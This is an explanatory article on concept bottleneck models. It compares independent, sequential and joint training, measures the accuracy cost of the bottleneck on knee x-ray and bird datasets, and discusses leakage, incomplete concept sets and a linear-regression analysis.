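# Independent, Sequential and Joint Training of Concept Bottleneck Models

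## What a concept bottleneck model is and how its two parts can be trained

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, and then computes its final answer from those estimates alone. For example, a model that grades osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray first estimates clinical findings, such as how far the space between the bones has narrowed and whether bone spurs have formed, and then computes a severity grade from those findings. An ordinary network would predict the grade directly from the pixels. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the x-ray can affect the grade only through them.

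The idea of predicting from intermediate concepts predates the name "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, matched faces using classifiers for describable traits such as gender and age, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals by their attributes in the same year. Networks that skipped the intermediate concepts soon became more accurate than such models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the modern form and compared three ways to train it.

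Reducing an image to ten or a hundred named quantities can discard information, so a designer needs a reason to do it. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist working with the model. She can read the intermediate findings and see that a severe grade goes with a narrow joint space. If she notices that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact, she can correct that value and have the model recompute the grade. She can also change the joint space to a healthy value and see whether the grade would still be severe.

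Other designs are less suited to correcting findings. Researchers can fit a probe, a small classifier that reads concepts off the internal activations of an ordinary network, but even a successful probe does not give them a way to change one finding without changing the others. A multi-task network predicts both the findings and the grade from shared features, so the findings are readable, but overwriting them does not change the grade. Adding a direct path from x-ray to grade alongside the concepts also interferes with corrections, because that path may still carry the finding that the radiologist has just corrected.

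Training a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels for every training image, but not for images at test time. On some datasets, the bottleneck also reduces accuracy.

### The three objectives

The input is *x* (the x-ray), its *k* true concepts are *c*, and its label is *y* (the grade). The concept predictor *g* maps *x* to predicted concepts *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), one number per concept. The label head *f* maps concepts to a predicted label, so the whole model computes *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a layer of any end-to-end network to *k* units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match one concept. Some later models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that the same three training regimes cover them too.

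Training uses two losses. $L_C$ measures the distance between a predicted concept and its annotation, and $L_Y$ measures the distance between the predicted label and the true label. The index *i* runs over training examples and *j* over concepts.

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\,y_i\big)$$

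One network learns to predict the radiologists' findings from x-rays. A separate network, the head, learns to grade knees using only the findings that radiologists wrote down. The head receives the first network's predictions, *ĝ*(*x*), only at test time.

Sequential training fits *g* in exactly the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to its output:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

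Here the head learns to grade knees from the findings as the concept predictor reports them, errors included.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda>0$$

The model should get the grade right and the findings right, and the concept-loss weight λ sets how much the findings count.

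As a control, Koh and colleagues also train an unconstrained model, which minimizes the task loss $L_Y$ alone. This model keeps the narrow layer of *k* units but does not train them to predict any finding. They also train a version without the narrow layer, to check whether the layer's width alone affects accuracy. Joint training approaches the unconstrained model as λ goes to zero. As λ grows without bound, the concept loss alone determines *g*, and joint training approaches sequential training.

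A made-up knee shows the difference. Suppose the radiologist recorded 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, the grade is 2, and the concept predictor outputs 1.4 and 1.7. Independent training gives the head the pair (1, 2) to match with the grade. Sequential training gives it (1.4, 1.7), so if the predictor habitually overrates narrowing, the head can learn to discount that value. Joint training also gives it predicted values, but then goes on to change them. Each update moves the parameters θ of the concept predictor against the gradient

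$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\left(\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \hat c}+\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat c}\right)\frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial \theta}$$

The term with λ moves the 1.4 back toward 1, while the other term moves it in whichever direction improves the grade prediction, which may be further from 1.

| Regime | What the head receives in training | What the head receives at test time | Does the task loss reach the concept predictor? |
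|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | Predicted concepts | No |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts from a frozen *g* | Predicted concepts | No |
| Joint | Predicted concepts from a *g* that is still changing | Predicted concepts | Yes, together with the weighted concept loss |
| Unconstrained model | Activations with no assigned meaning | The same kind of activations | Yes, and no other loss does |

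Only the independent head is trained on a different kind of input from the one it receives in use. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) call this a train-test mismatch in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*. Independent and sequential training fit the concept predictor to the same objective, so a difference in task accuracy between them comes from the head, apart from random variation between training runs. A jointly trained model can differ from both in its concept predictor or its head.

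### Task accuracy, concept accuracy and interventions

Researchers judge a trained model on three things, which Espinosa Zarlenga lists as task fidelity, concept fidelity and intervenability.

Task accuracy is how well *f*(*g*(*x*)) predicts the label. The usual measure is root mean square error for knee grades and the share of photographs classified correctly for bird species. A useful reference point is the true-concept ceiling, which is the task accuracy of a head that receives true concepts both in training and at test time. It measures how well the head could predict the label from the annotated concepts if the concept predictor made no mistakes.

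Concept accuracy measures how well *g*(*x*) predicts the annotated concepts, usually averaged over all of them. The average can hide a concept that the model predicts badly. A high score on held-out images also doesn't prove that the model relies on the right evidence, since spurious correlations in the training data may hold in those images too. A low score is easier to interpret, because if the predicted bone-spur value has little to do with bone spurs, there is no reason to expect that correcting it will help.

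An intervention replaces a predicted concept *ĉⱼ* with its true value *cⱼ* and recomputes the label. In experiments, the true values usually come from the dataset's annotations rather than from an expert. An intervention curve plots task accuracy as the number of replaced concepts increases from one to *k*. It tests whether the head uses the concepts as an expert would, which concept accuracy and task accuracy without interventions cannot show. A model may predict every concept well and still respond badly when someone corrects one.

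A radiologist can intervene by correcting a concept value or, as Espinosa Zarlenga points out, by supplying a finding as a hint before the model has processed the image. Both interventions change a value inside the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling value could still improve the predicted grade, although reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

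*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) gives a different list: interpretability (a user can tell which concepts matter for the label), predictability (the label follows from the concepts alone) and intervenability. Predictability in this sense is a stricter demand than task accuracy, because a model that grades knees very well still fails it if the grade depends on something other than the findings.

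### Hard, soft and logit concepts

For a yes-or-no concept such as "has black wings", the concept predictor first produces a logit, a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns the logit into a probability, and a threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the probability into 0 or 1. The head can take the logit, the probability (a soft concept) or the binary value (a hard concept) as input. For example, if two photographs get logits of 2.2 and 0.4, their soft concepts are 0.90 and 0.60, but their hard concepts are both 1, which removes the difference in confidence between the two predictions.

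Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, spell out the hard procedure for concepts that exclude one another, such as wing colors: a softmax function spreads the probability over the options, and the model keeps only the most likely one. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the threshold. Their hard model averages the head's output over the possible 0/1 concept vectors, each weighted by its predicted probability:

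$$p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c\mid x)}\big[p(y\mid c)\big]$$

Whether the concepts are hard or soft is a separate choice from the training regime, though the literature often treats them as one. Both of these papers train their hard models independently and allow all three regimes for soft ones. An independently trained head accepts either form at test time without retraining. In the 2020 bird experiments, the sequential and joint heads took logits as input, which makes corrections awkward because a true value of 1 has no obvious equivalent on an unbounded scale and the experimenter has to choose one. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), most later papers report the soft, jointly trained version, so that is the first version to check for when a baseline is labeled only "CBM".

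Leakage occurs when a concept prediction carries information about the label or other concepts that the true concept does not. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail. But if the concept predictor rates fur slightly above tail for cats and the reverse for dogs, the head can use that difference to tell them apart.

Fur and tail are also an incomplete concept set for that task. A complete set contains everything in the input that is relevant to the label. In information theory notation, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0, meaning that the image gives no further information about the label once the concepts are known.

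### The knee and bird datasets

Koh and colleagues ran their comparison on two datasets, which differ in how their concepts came about.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and followed them over repeated clinic visits, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by NIAMS, the US arthritis research institute. Koh and colleagues used the first visit and four yearly follow-ups. They kept 4,172 patients and counted each knee at each visit as one observation, for a total of 36,369. They split the data by patient, so no one's knees appear in both the training and test sets.

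The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard radiological scale of severity, which runs from 0 to 4. The ten concepts are five findings, each recorded for the inner and outer sides of the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs on the femur, bone spurs on the tibia, and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) of the femur and of the tibia. All ten are ordinal (they have ordered degrees). The model predicts them as numbers by regression, so the hard, soft and logit forms do not apply. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other findings, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training x-rays lacked them.

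These annotations have gaps. The study's radiologists assessed findings other than joint-space narrowing only in people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing findings to zero, so a zero for bone spurs can mean that nobody checked for them. Because the concepts then cannot separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, the researchers merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3. Two radiologists read each grade and each joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements. A single reader supplied every other finding, so the "true" value in a simulated correction is often one radiologist's opinion.

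Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the task is to name the species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labeled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape, with one worker per attribute. One worker might call a belly red where another chose rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", for example, all of them get that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 binary concepts. Absent labels outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one on average, so a predictor that always answers "absent" gets about 90% concept accuracy.

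The vote also overrides what individual photographs show. Females and young birds may lack the markings of the majority, and a perched bird may hide its legs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original annotations. The two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers had marked as most certain raised the figure to about 84%, so uncertain annotations are not the main cause of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked the concept as present and the vote changed it to absent.

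On CUB, a predictor that matched the per-image annotations perfectly would have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above that only by recognizing the species and filling in its typical traits, including those that the photograph does not show. Since all images of a species share one concept vector, a model that identifies the species correctly can infer all 112 concepts and score 100%. Knee grades do not determine the concepts in this way, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

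## Measuring what the bottleneck costs in task accuracy

If a concept bottleneck model correctly classifies the bird species in 76% of photographs and an unconstrained model does so in 82%, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by six percentage points. The remedy depends on the cause, which this comparison doesn't reveal. If the annotators never recorded a property that separates two species, someone has to annotate it, and more training images won't help. If they recorded the property but the concept predictor predicts it incorrectly, more images or a better backbone (the large pretrained network that processes the image) may well help.

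### Separating missing concepts from mispredicted ones

Three measurements distinguish the two causes, and all can be made before choosing a training regime. The first is $A_{\text{unc}}$, the task accuracy of an unconstrained model with the same backbone and data split as the bottleneck model. The second is the true-concept ceiling, $A_{\text{true}}$, which requires training only a head. This takes little compute because the head's input is a short list of concept values. The third is concept accuracy, which requires the concept predictor *g* and is best measured separately for each concept.

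If *A* is the task accuracy of the bottleneck model itself, its shortfall splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{unc}}-A=(A_{\text{unc}}-A_{\text{true}})+(A_{\text{true}}-A)$$

The first bracket is the loss from missing concepts, or how far task accuracy with perfect concept values falls below that of the unconstrained model. It is often negative, because the ceiling head receives concepts from an annotator while the unconstrained model has only pixels. The second bracket is the loss from mispredicted concepts. When it is large, the per-concept accuracies usually show which concepts are responsible.

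In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two invented types of robot, using a known rule that assigns the type from body parts. An ordinary network trained end to end classified 88% of them correctly. A bottleneck model that used the rule's own seven concepts reached 84.5%, and 92.0% once the experimenters had corrected every concept. The concepts left out nothing important, and the model fell short because it mispredicted them. In particular, it detected knees no better than chance.

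The researchers then replaced the concept for foot shape with a list of the specific foot types that appeared in the training pictures, as an annotator working from a limited sample might. Accuracy fell to 77.6%. With every concept corrected, it was 85.7%. The model was now 10.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, with 2.3 points due to missing concepts and 8.1 to mispredicted ones. The missing concepts were foot types absent from the list, which 40% of the test robots had. With all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the others.

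This calculation uses the accuracy after correcting every concept as a stand-in for the ceiling. That accuracy equals the ceiling if the head learned from true concepts, as in independent training. A head that learned from predicted concepts can do worse on true ones, so Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, train a separate head on the true concepts and use its accuracy as the reference.

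The ceiling also depends on the form of the head. Parisini and colleagues made the label rule nonlinear in three synthetic datasets where a linear head had scored 1.000 with true concepts. The linear head's ceiling dropped to 0.687, 0.807 and 0.859, although no concept was missing. A more flexible head is therefore worth trying before paying annotators for more concepts.

No head of any form can exceed the accuracy of always guessing the most likely label for each combination of concepts:

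$$A_{\text{best}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{y}\,p(y\mid c)\Big]$$

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of clothing pictures. If the most specific concept available for a garment is "top", T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values. When the three are equally common, the best possible head gets a third of them right.

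However, leakage can raise a bottleneck model's accuracy above this limit, and Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as that surplus, max(*A* − *A*_best, 0). A surplus of zero doesn't rule leakage out, since a model may gain a few points from leaked information and lose as many to mispredicted concepts. If a bottleneck model matches the unconstrained one on a task where this limit is low, leakage may be the reason.

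### Task and concept errors on knees and birds

The table gives the test errors that Koh and colleagues reported in 2020, with two standard deviations over random seeds. The knee errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), with the concepts rescaled to a common spread. The bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
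|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 0.240 ± 0.012 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| Unconstrained | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 (probe) | 0.175 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.004 (probe) |
| Unconstrained, no narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | – | 0.173 ± 0.003 | – |
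| Multi-task | 0.425 ± 0.010 | – | 0.162 ± 0.002 | – |

Within each dataset, the bottleneck and unconstrained models use the same standard image network as a backbone, ResNet-18 for knees and Inception-v3 for birds. The head is a small three-layer network for knees and a single linear layer for birds. For joint training, Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on validation data, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Removing the narrow layer from the unconstrained model made almost no difference, so the layer's width does not cause the loss in accuracy.

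On the bird dataset, the bottleneck lowers task accuracy by 6.5 points with independent training, 6.8 with sequential training and 2.4 with joint training. The difference between independent and sequential training is within the variation between seeds. Joint training avoids nearly two thirds of the drop because it also trains the concept predictor on the task loss.

Joint training's concept error on birds is 0.031, no worse than the 0.034 of the other two regimes. This may be because a bird's species determines all of its concept labels, so a concept predictor that gets better at recognizing species also gets better at predicting concepts. A knee's grade does not determine its concept labels, and on knees joint training has the highest concept error of the three regimes, though the difference is small and the results vary more between seeds.

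The error of 0.199 comes from a joint model whose head takes logits as input. With the same λ and a head that takes probabilities, the error was 0.224, which recovers only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues suspected that the sigmoid makes the model harder to optimize. Most later papers use the version with probabilities as their baseline, so 0.224 is the fairer figure to compare with their results.

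The loss on birds comes entirely from mispredicted concepts. When Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) corrected every concept on the same dataset in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the species error fell to zero. A concept error of 3.4% leads to a species error of 24% because 3.4% of 112 concepts is almost four wrong concepts per photograph on average. Shin and colleagues also measured how the species error grows with the number of wrong concepts, and a single mistake raised it by 25%.

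The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on the knee x-ray task. Sequential and joint training both give an error 0.023 lower than the unconstrained model's, a difference well outside the variation between seeds. Independent training lowers the error by only 0.006, which is within that variation. The bottleneck models probably do better because they are trained on ten radiological findings per x-ray as well as the grade, while the unconstrained model is trained on the grade alone. The multi-task model, which is trained on the same findings but does not have to predict the grade through them, also improves on the unconstrained model, with an error of 0.425.

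This makes the multi-task model a useful second baseline for anyone who already has concept annotations. On birds, its error is 0.162. Joint training's error is 3.7 percentage points higher than that, compared with 2.4 points higher than the unconstrained model's. On knees, sequential and joint training still have slightly lower error than the multi-task model. The extra supervision also reduces the amount of training data needed for knees. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays matched the unconstrained model trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues found no comparable reduction on birds.

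These losses in accuracy apply to test images that resemble the training images. Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one type of place for training, then reshuffled the pairings for testing. The unconstrained model's error rose to 62.7%, while the three bottleneck models had errors between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so "black wings" appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any of them. The researchers designed the experiment to favor concepts over backgrounds, and they warn that an arbitrary set of concepts may not make a model more robust.

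### Why the gap differs from one dataset to the next

An incomplete concept set limits task accuracy, however well the concept predictor works. Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from their three synthetic datasets, and the maximum accuracy attainable from the remaining concepts fell from 1.000 to 0.786, 0.749 and 0.655. Without leakage, no training regime can recover those 21 to 35 percentage points.

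The share of missing concepts is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. Shin and colleagues hid half of the 100 concepts in their synthetic dataset, and the error was only about 13% after they corrected all the visible ones. The classes in this dataset come in pairs that differ in just two concepts. Hiding half of the concepts at random hides both of those for about a quarter of the pairs, and a model can then only guess between the two classes, which gives an expected error of 12.5%. Hiding a concept therefore lowers accuracy only if no visible concept separates the same two labels.

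The problem appears on real images in SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 photographs of skin disease. Shin and colleagues used 22 of its concepts to predict whether a condition was benign or malignant. Since 87% of the images belong to one class, they averaged the error over the two classes, so guessing gives an error of 50%. Even with all 22 concepts corrected, an independently trained model still had an error of about 29%. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept set is too limited, though some of the error may be due to their use of a linear head.

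Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need.

**The number of concepts.** In 2026 he trained bottleneck models on CUB with varying numbers of concepts. Models that let little label information leak into their concepts, such as independently trained ones, lost the most accuracy when they had fewer concepts. With 22 of the 112 concepts, the independently trained model identified only 47.6% of birds correctly. It still predicted the concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 93.9%. When a model predicts concepts well but has poor task accuracy, missing concepts are the likely cause. Some models that carry extra information past the concepts do much better with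 the same 22, and one reached 73.3%.

Twenty-two concepts could in principle tell all 200 species apart, since even eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations. But these 22 come from 7 groups of related concepts, such as wing color, picked at random from the dataset's 28, and many species presumably share the same values for all 22. When concept labels are set per class, as they are here, the highest accuracy they allow can be calculated without training a model. If the classes are equally common, it is the number of distinct combinations of concept values found among the classes, divided by the number of classes.

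Adding concepts can also reduce accuracy, because each one is another chance for a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that checks completed Sudoku boards. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all of them hold. If each concept is wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{27}$$

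The share of boards with at least one wrong concept comes to 24% when ε, the error rate of each concept detector, is 1%, and 56% when ε is 3%. In the Sudoku experiment, lower image resolution made each detector only a few points less accurate, but this share rose from a quarter to more than half. Most tasks tolerate concept errors better than Sudoku does because their concepts overlap. Even so, Koh and colleagues found that including rare knee findings, such as cysts, made the predicted grades worse, because the model had too few positive examples to learn them.

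The 100% ceiling on CUB comes partly from the majority vote within each species, which gives every image of a species the same concept values. When Shin and colleagues let concepts vary within a class in their synthetic data, the error rose both before and after correction, because two classes could share the same concept values. They also found that the majority vote greatly improves task accuracy on CUB.

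In their example, most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a minority show white ones, and the model tends to name those birds correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts. The published gaps on CUB therefore probably understate how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose if the concepts had to describe each photograph. But labelling each image separately doesn't always reduce accuracy, as the knee results show.

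Noise in the images makes concepts harder to predict but doesn't change the ceiling. In Shin and colleagues' synthetic data, the error was near zero without any corrections when the noise was very low. Halving the error took two concept corrections with moderate noise and 17 with extreme noise.

Noise in the annotations does more damage, because the concept predictor learns from wrong values and the "true" concepts used to measure the ceiling are also wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and judged that six of the ten most common datasets have noisy concept labels. CUB is one of the six, and 72 of the papers use it, so much of what is known about the accuracy lost to a bottleneck comes from this one unusual dataset.

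### Gaps on larger image collections

A fair comparison must use the same backbone with and without the bottleneck. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons on ImageNet100, a set of 100 categories from the ImageNet photo collection, and Places365, which has 365 types of scene.

In these experiments, the language model GPT-3 generated a list of concepts from the class names, and a vision-language model, which measures how well a text fits an image, scored every image for every concept. No human annotated the concepts. The concept predictor learned to reproduce the scores from the backbone's features, and the head then learned from those predictions, which makes the training sequential. The unconstrained model is a linear classifier on the same features. In the rows marked "with distillation", the head also learned to match the unconstrained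 model's outputs.

| Dataset | Shared backbone | Regime | Unconstrained accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | Sequential | 91.30% | 82.27% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | Sequential, with distillation | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet100 | DINOv2 | Sequential, with distillation | 92.72% | 89.28% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet100 | Franca | Sequential, with distillation | 94.10% | 88.40% | 5.7 |
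| ImageNet100 | Perception Encoder | Sequential, with distillation | 96.56% | 93.56% | 3.0 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | Sequential | 47.33% | 33.64% | 13.7 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | Sequential, with distillation | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.9 |

Without distillation, both gaps are larger than any of the gaps on birds, and distillation closes only part of them. The concept scores in every row come from SAIL, a vision-language model. Replacing SAIL with another such model, SigLIP, shrinks the gap on ImageNet100 to 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.4 for Perception Encoder. The source of the concept scores can thus matter more than the head's training method. Tapli and colleagues caution that the distilled models still need checking for leakage.

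A small gap can also be meaningless. In several recent designs, both the concept predictor and the head are linear maps on the backbone's features *z*. The model then computes

$$\hat y = W_f W_c\, z = W z$$

which is a single linear classifier. With enough concepts, it can match the unconstrained model whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues built such a model with random strings of letters as its concepts, and it still scored over 85% on ImageNet100. After they added a non-linear layer to the concept predictor, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy on that dataset by roughly 25 points. The models in the table have this layer. For any other model with a suspiciously small gap, retraining it with nonsense concepts is a quick test.

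Comparisons across papers seldom hold the backbone fixed. Tapli and colleagues report 92.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using the best backbone they tried, and list 65.13% for an earlier bottleneck model. On ImageNet100, changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder raised the accuracy of a model without a bottleneck by more than five points. The 27-point difference on CIFAR-100 therefore does not measure progress in bottleneck design.

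### When a bottleneck should help: the linear case

The knee results raise the question of when a bottleneck should improve accuracy. Koh and colleagues worked out an answer for linear regression. The input *X* has *d* independent, normally distributed components with variance $\sigma_X^2$, and the *k* concepts and the label follow

$$C = XB+\epsilon_1,\qquad Y = Cb+\epsilon_2$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept, and $\epsilon_2$ is noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$ in the label. The columns of *B* are orthonormal, and *b* has length 1. The concepts are complete because the input affects the label only through them. A linear model also has the correct form for this data.

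The independent bottleneck model fits *B* by least squares on *n* examples of inputs with concepts, and fits *b* on *n* separate examples of concepts with labels. The unconstrained model fits the product *Bb* directly on *n* examples of inputs with labels. Even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2$, because it cannot foresee the noise. The excess error is whatever a fitted model adds to that. As *n* grows, the ratio of the two excess errors approaches a limit that satisfies

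$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, unconstrained}}\;\le\;1-\frac{1-k/d}{1+\sigma_C^2/\sigma_Y^2}$$

The unconstrained model estimates *d* coefficients from labels that contain both concept noise and label noise. In the bottleneck model, label noise affects only the *k* coefficients of the head, and only concept noise affects the concept predictor. The bottleneck therefore helps most when the concepts are few relative to the size of the input and less noisy than the label.

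With *k* = 10, *d* = 100, a label noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.18, so the bottleneck model has less than a fifth of the unconstrained model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.55.

The ratio of 0.18 compares two excess errors that both vanish as the data grow. With $\sigma_X^2$ = 1, the exact formulas give excess errors of about 0.020 and 0.122 for *n* = 1,000, on top of an unavoidable error of 1.1. For *n* = 100,000, they are about 0.0002 and 0.0011, a difference too small to matter even though the ratio has hardly changed.

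The analysis loosely fits the knee results, where ten findings summarized a large image and the sequential model needed only a quarter of the data. However, it covers independent training, which performed worst of the three regimes on knees. It also gives the bottleneck model two sets of *n* examples and the unconstrained model only one.

Completeness is the assumption that matters most. As long as *k* is no larger than *d*, the bound never exceeds 1, so in this setting a bottleneck cannot increase error given enough data. But the label may also depend on a part of the input that no concept captures. If that part contributes a variance of τ² to the label, the bottleneck model's excess error includes τ² however much data it gets, while the unconstrained model can learn the missing part. In the example above, a τ² of about 0.1 is enough to cancel the bottleneck's advantage at *n* = 1,000, and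 about 0.0009 is enough at *n* = 100,000.

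## Independent training of the label head on true concepts

In the linear analysis, the concept predictor and the head learned from separate sets of examples. Independent training allows this on any task, because neither part needs the other until someone uses the model. The drawback is that the head learns from true concepts but then receives predicted ones.

### Fitting the two parts

For the knee model, the procedure has four steps.

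1. Fit the concept predictor *g* to x-rays with annotated findings. This step does not use the grades.
2. Fit the head *f* to findings and grades. This step does not use the x-rays, so it is an ordinary regression on a table with ten columns of findings.
3. For yes-or-no concepts, choose between soft and hard inputs to the head. Knee findings need no such choice.
4. Connect the two parts and measure the task accuracy of *f*(*g*(*x*)) on held-out x-rays that have grades.

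Steps 1 and 2 can run at the same time, even in different institutions. A hospital might have annotated x-rays without grades, and a registry might have findings and grades but no images. Together they could train the model if "moderate narrowing" means the same thing in both places. Only step 4 needs x-rays with grades.

The head doesn't have to be a neural network, since no gradient passes through it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use a decision tree. Comparing candidate heads on predicted concepts is better than comparing them on true ones, because two heads can agree on every true combination of concepts and still differ on the values in between.

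### Replacing one part without retraining the other

Keeping the parts of a system separate can be very useful in medicine. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks to decide how urgently a patient needs an eye specialist. One network turns a three-dimensional eye scan into a map of tissue types, and the other recommends a referral from the map. The map is much richer than a short list of concepts, but it has the same role. The tissue network learned from 877 partly hand-labeled scans, and the referral network from 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

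On scans from another manufacturer's device, the system made the wrong recommendation for 46.6% of patients. The researchers hand-labeled 152 scans from the new device, retrained the tissue network and left the referral network unchanged. The error fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients) without any new referral decisions for training.

The referral network learned from predicted maps, so this was sequential training. Replacing the concept predictor should be at least as easy with independent training, because the label head has never adapted to a particular predictor's errors.

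After joint training, a concept predictor may not work with another model's label head. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, jointly trained five models from different random seeds and paired each concept predictor with the other models' heads. On CUB, with a concept-loss weight of 1, swapping heads lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. On an artificial task with five classes of colored shapes and a weight of 0.01, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 20.5%, which is about chance. Each predictor and its head had learned their own code. An independently trained head can't learn such a code because its training doesn't use any predictor's output.

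The head may need updating when the relation between concepts and outcomes changes, even if the concepts keep their meaning. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) describes a clinical model that allows such an update. That model uses a joint loss. With independent training, the update would require only a recent table of concepts and outcomes.

### When the mismatch costs nothing

Koh and colleagues expected the mismatch to lower accuracy when nobody corrects the concepts, but the difference from sequential training was small on the knee dataset and negligible on the bird dataset. Zhang and colleagues also write that independent training tends to perform worse. However, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports similar results for independent and joint training on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products with and without defects.

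Under some conditions the mismatch has no cost at all. Suppose that the goal is to minimize squared error, so that the best possible prediction from an x-ray is the average label given that x-ray, E[*y* | *x*]. Suppose also that:

- the concepts are complete;
- the average label is a linear function of the true concepts, *f*(*c*) = *a* + *b*ᵀ*c*, and the head has learned this function;
- the concept predictor outputs the conditional mean, *ĉ* = E[*c* | *x*], which is the average of the true concepts over all cases that look like this one.

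Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(c)\mid x\big]=a+b^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[c\mid x]=f(\hat c)$$

The first equality uses completeness, the second uses linearity, and the third uses the conditional mean. The head therefore makes the best possible prediction from the x-ray even though it was trained only on true concepts, and fitting it to predicted concepts instead could not improve it.

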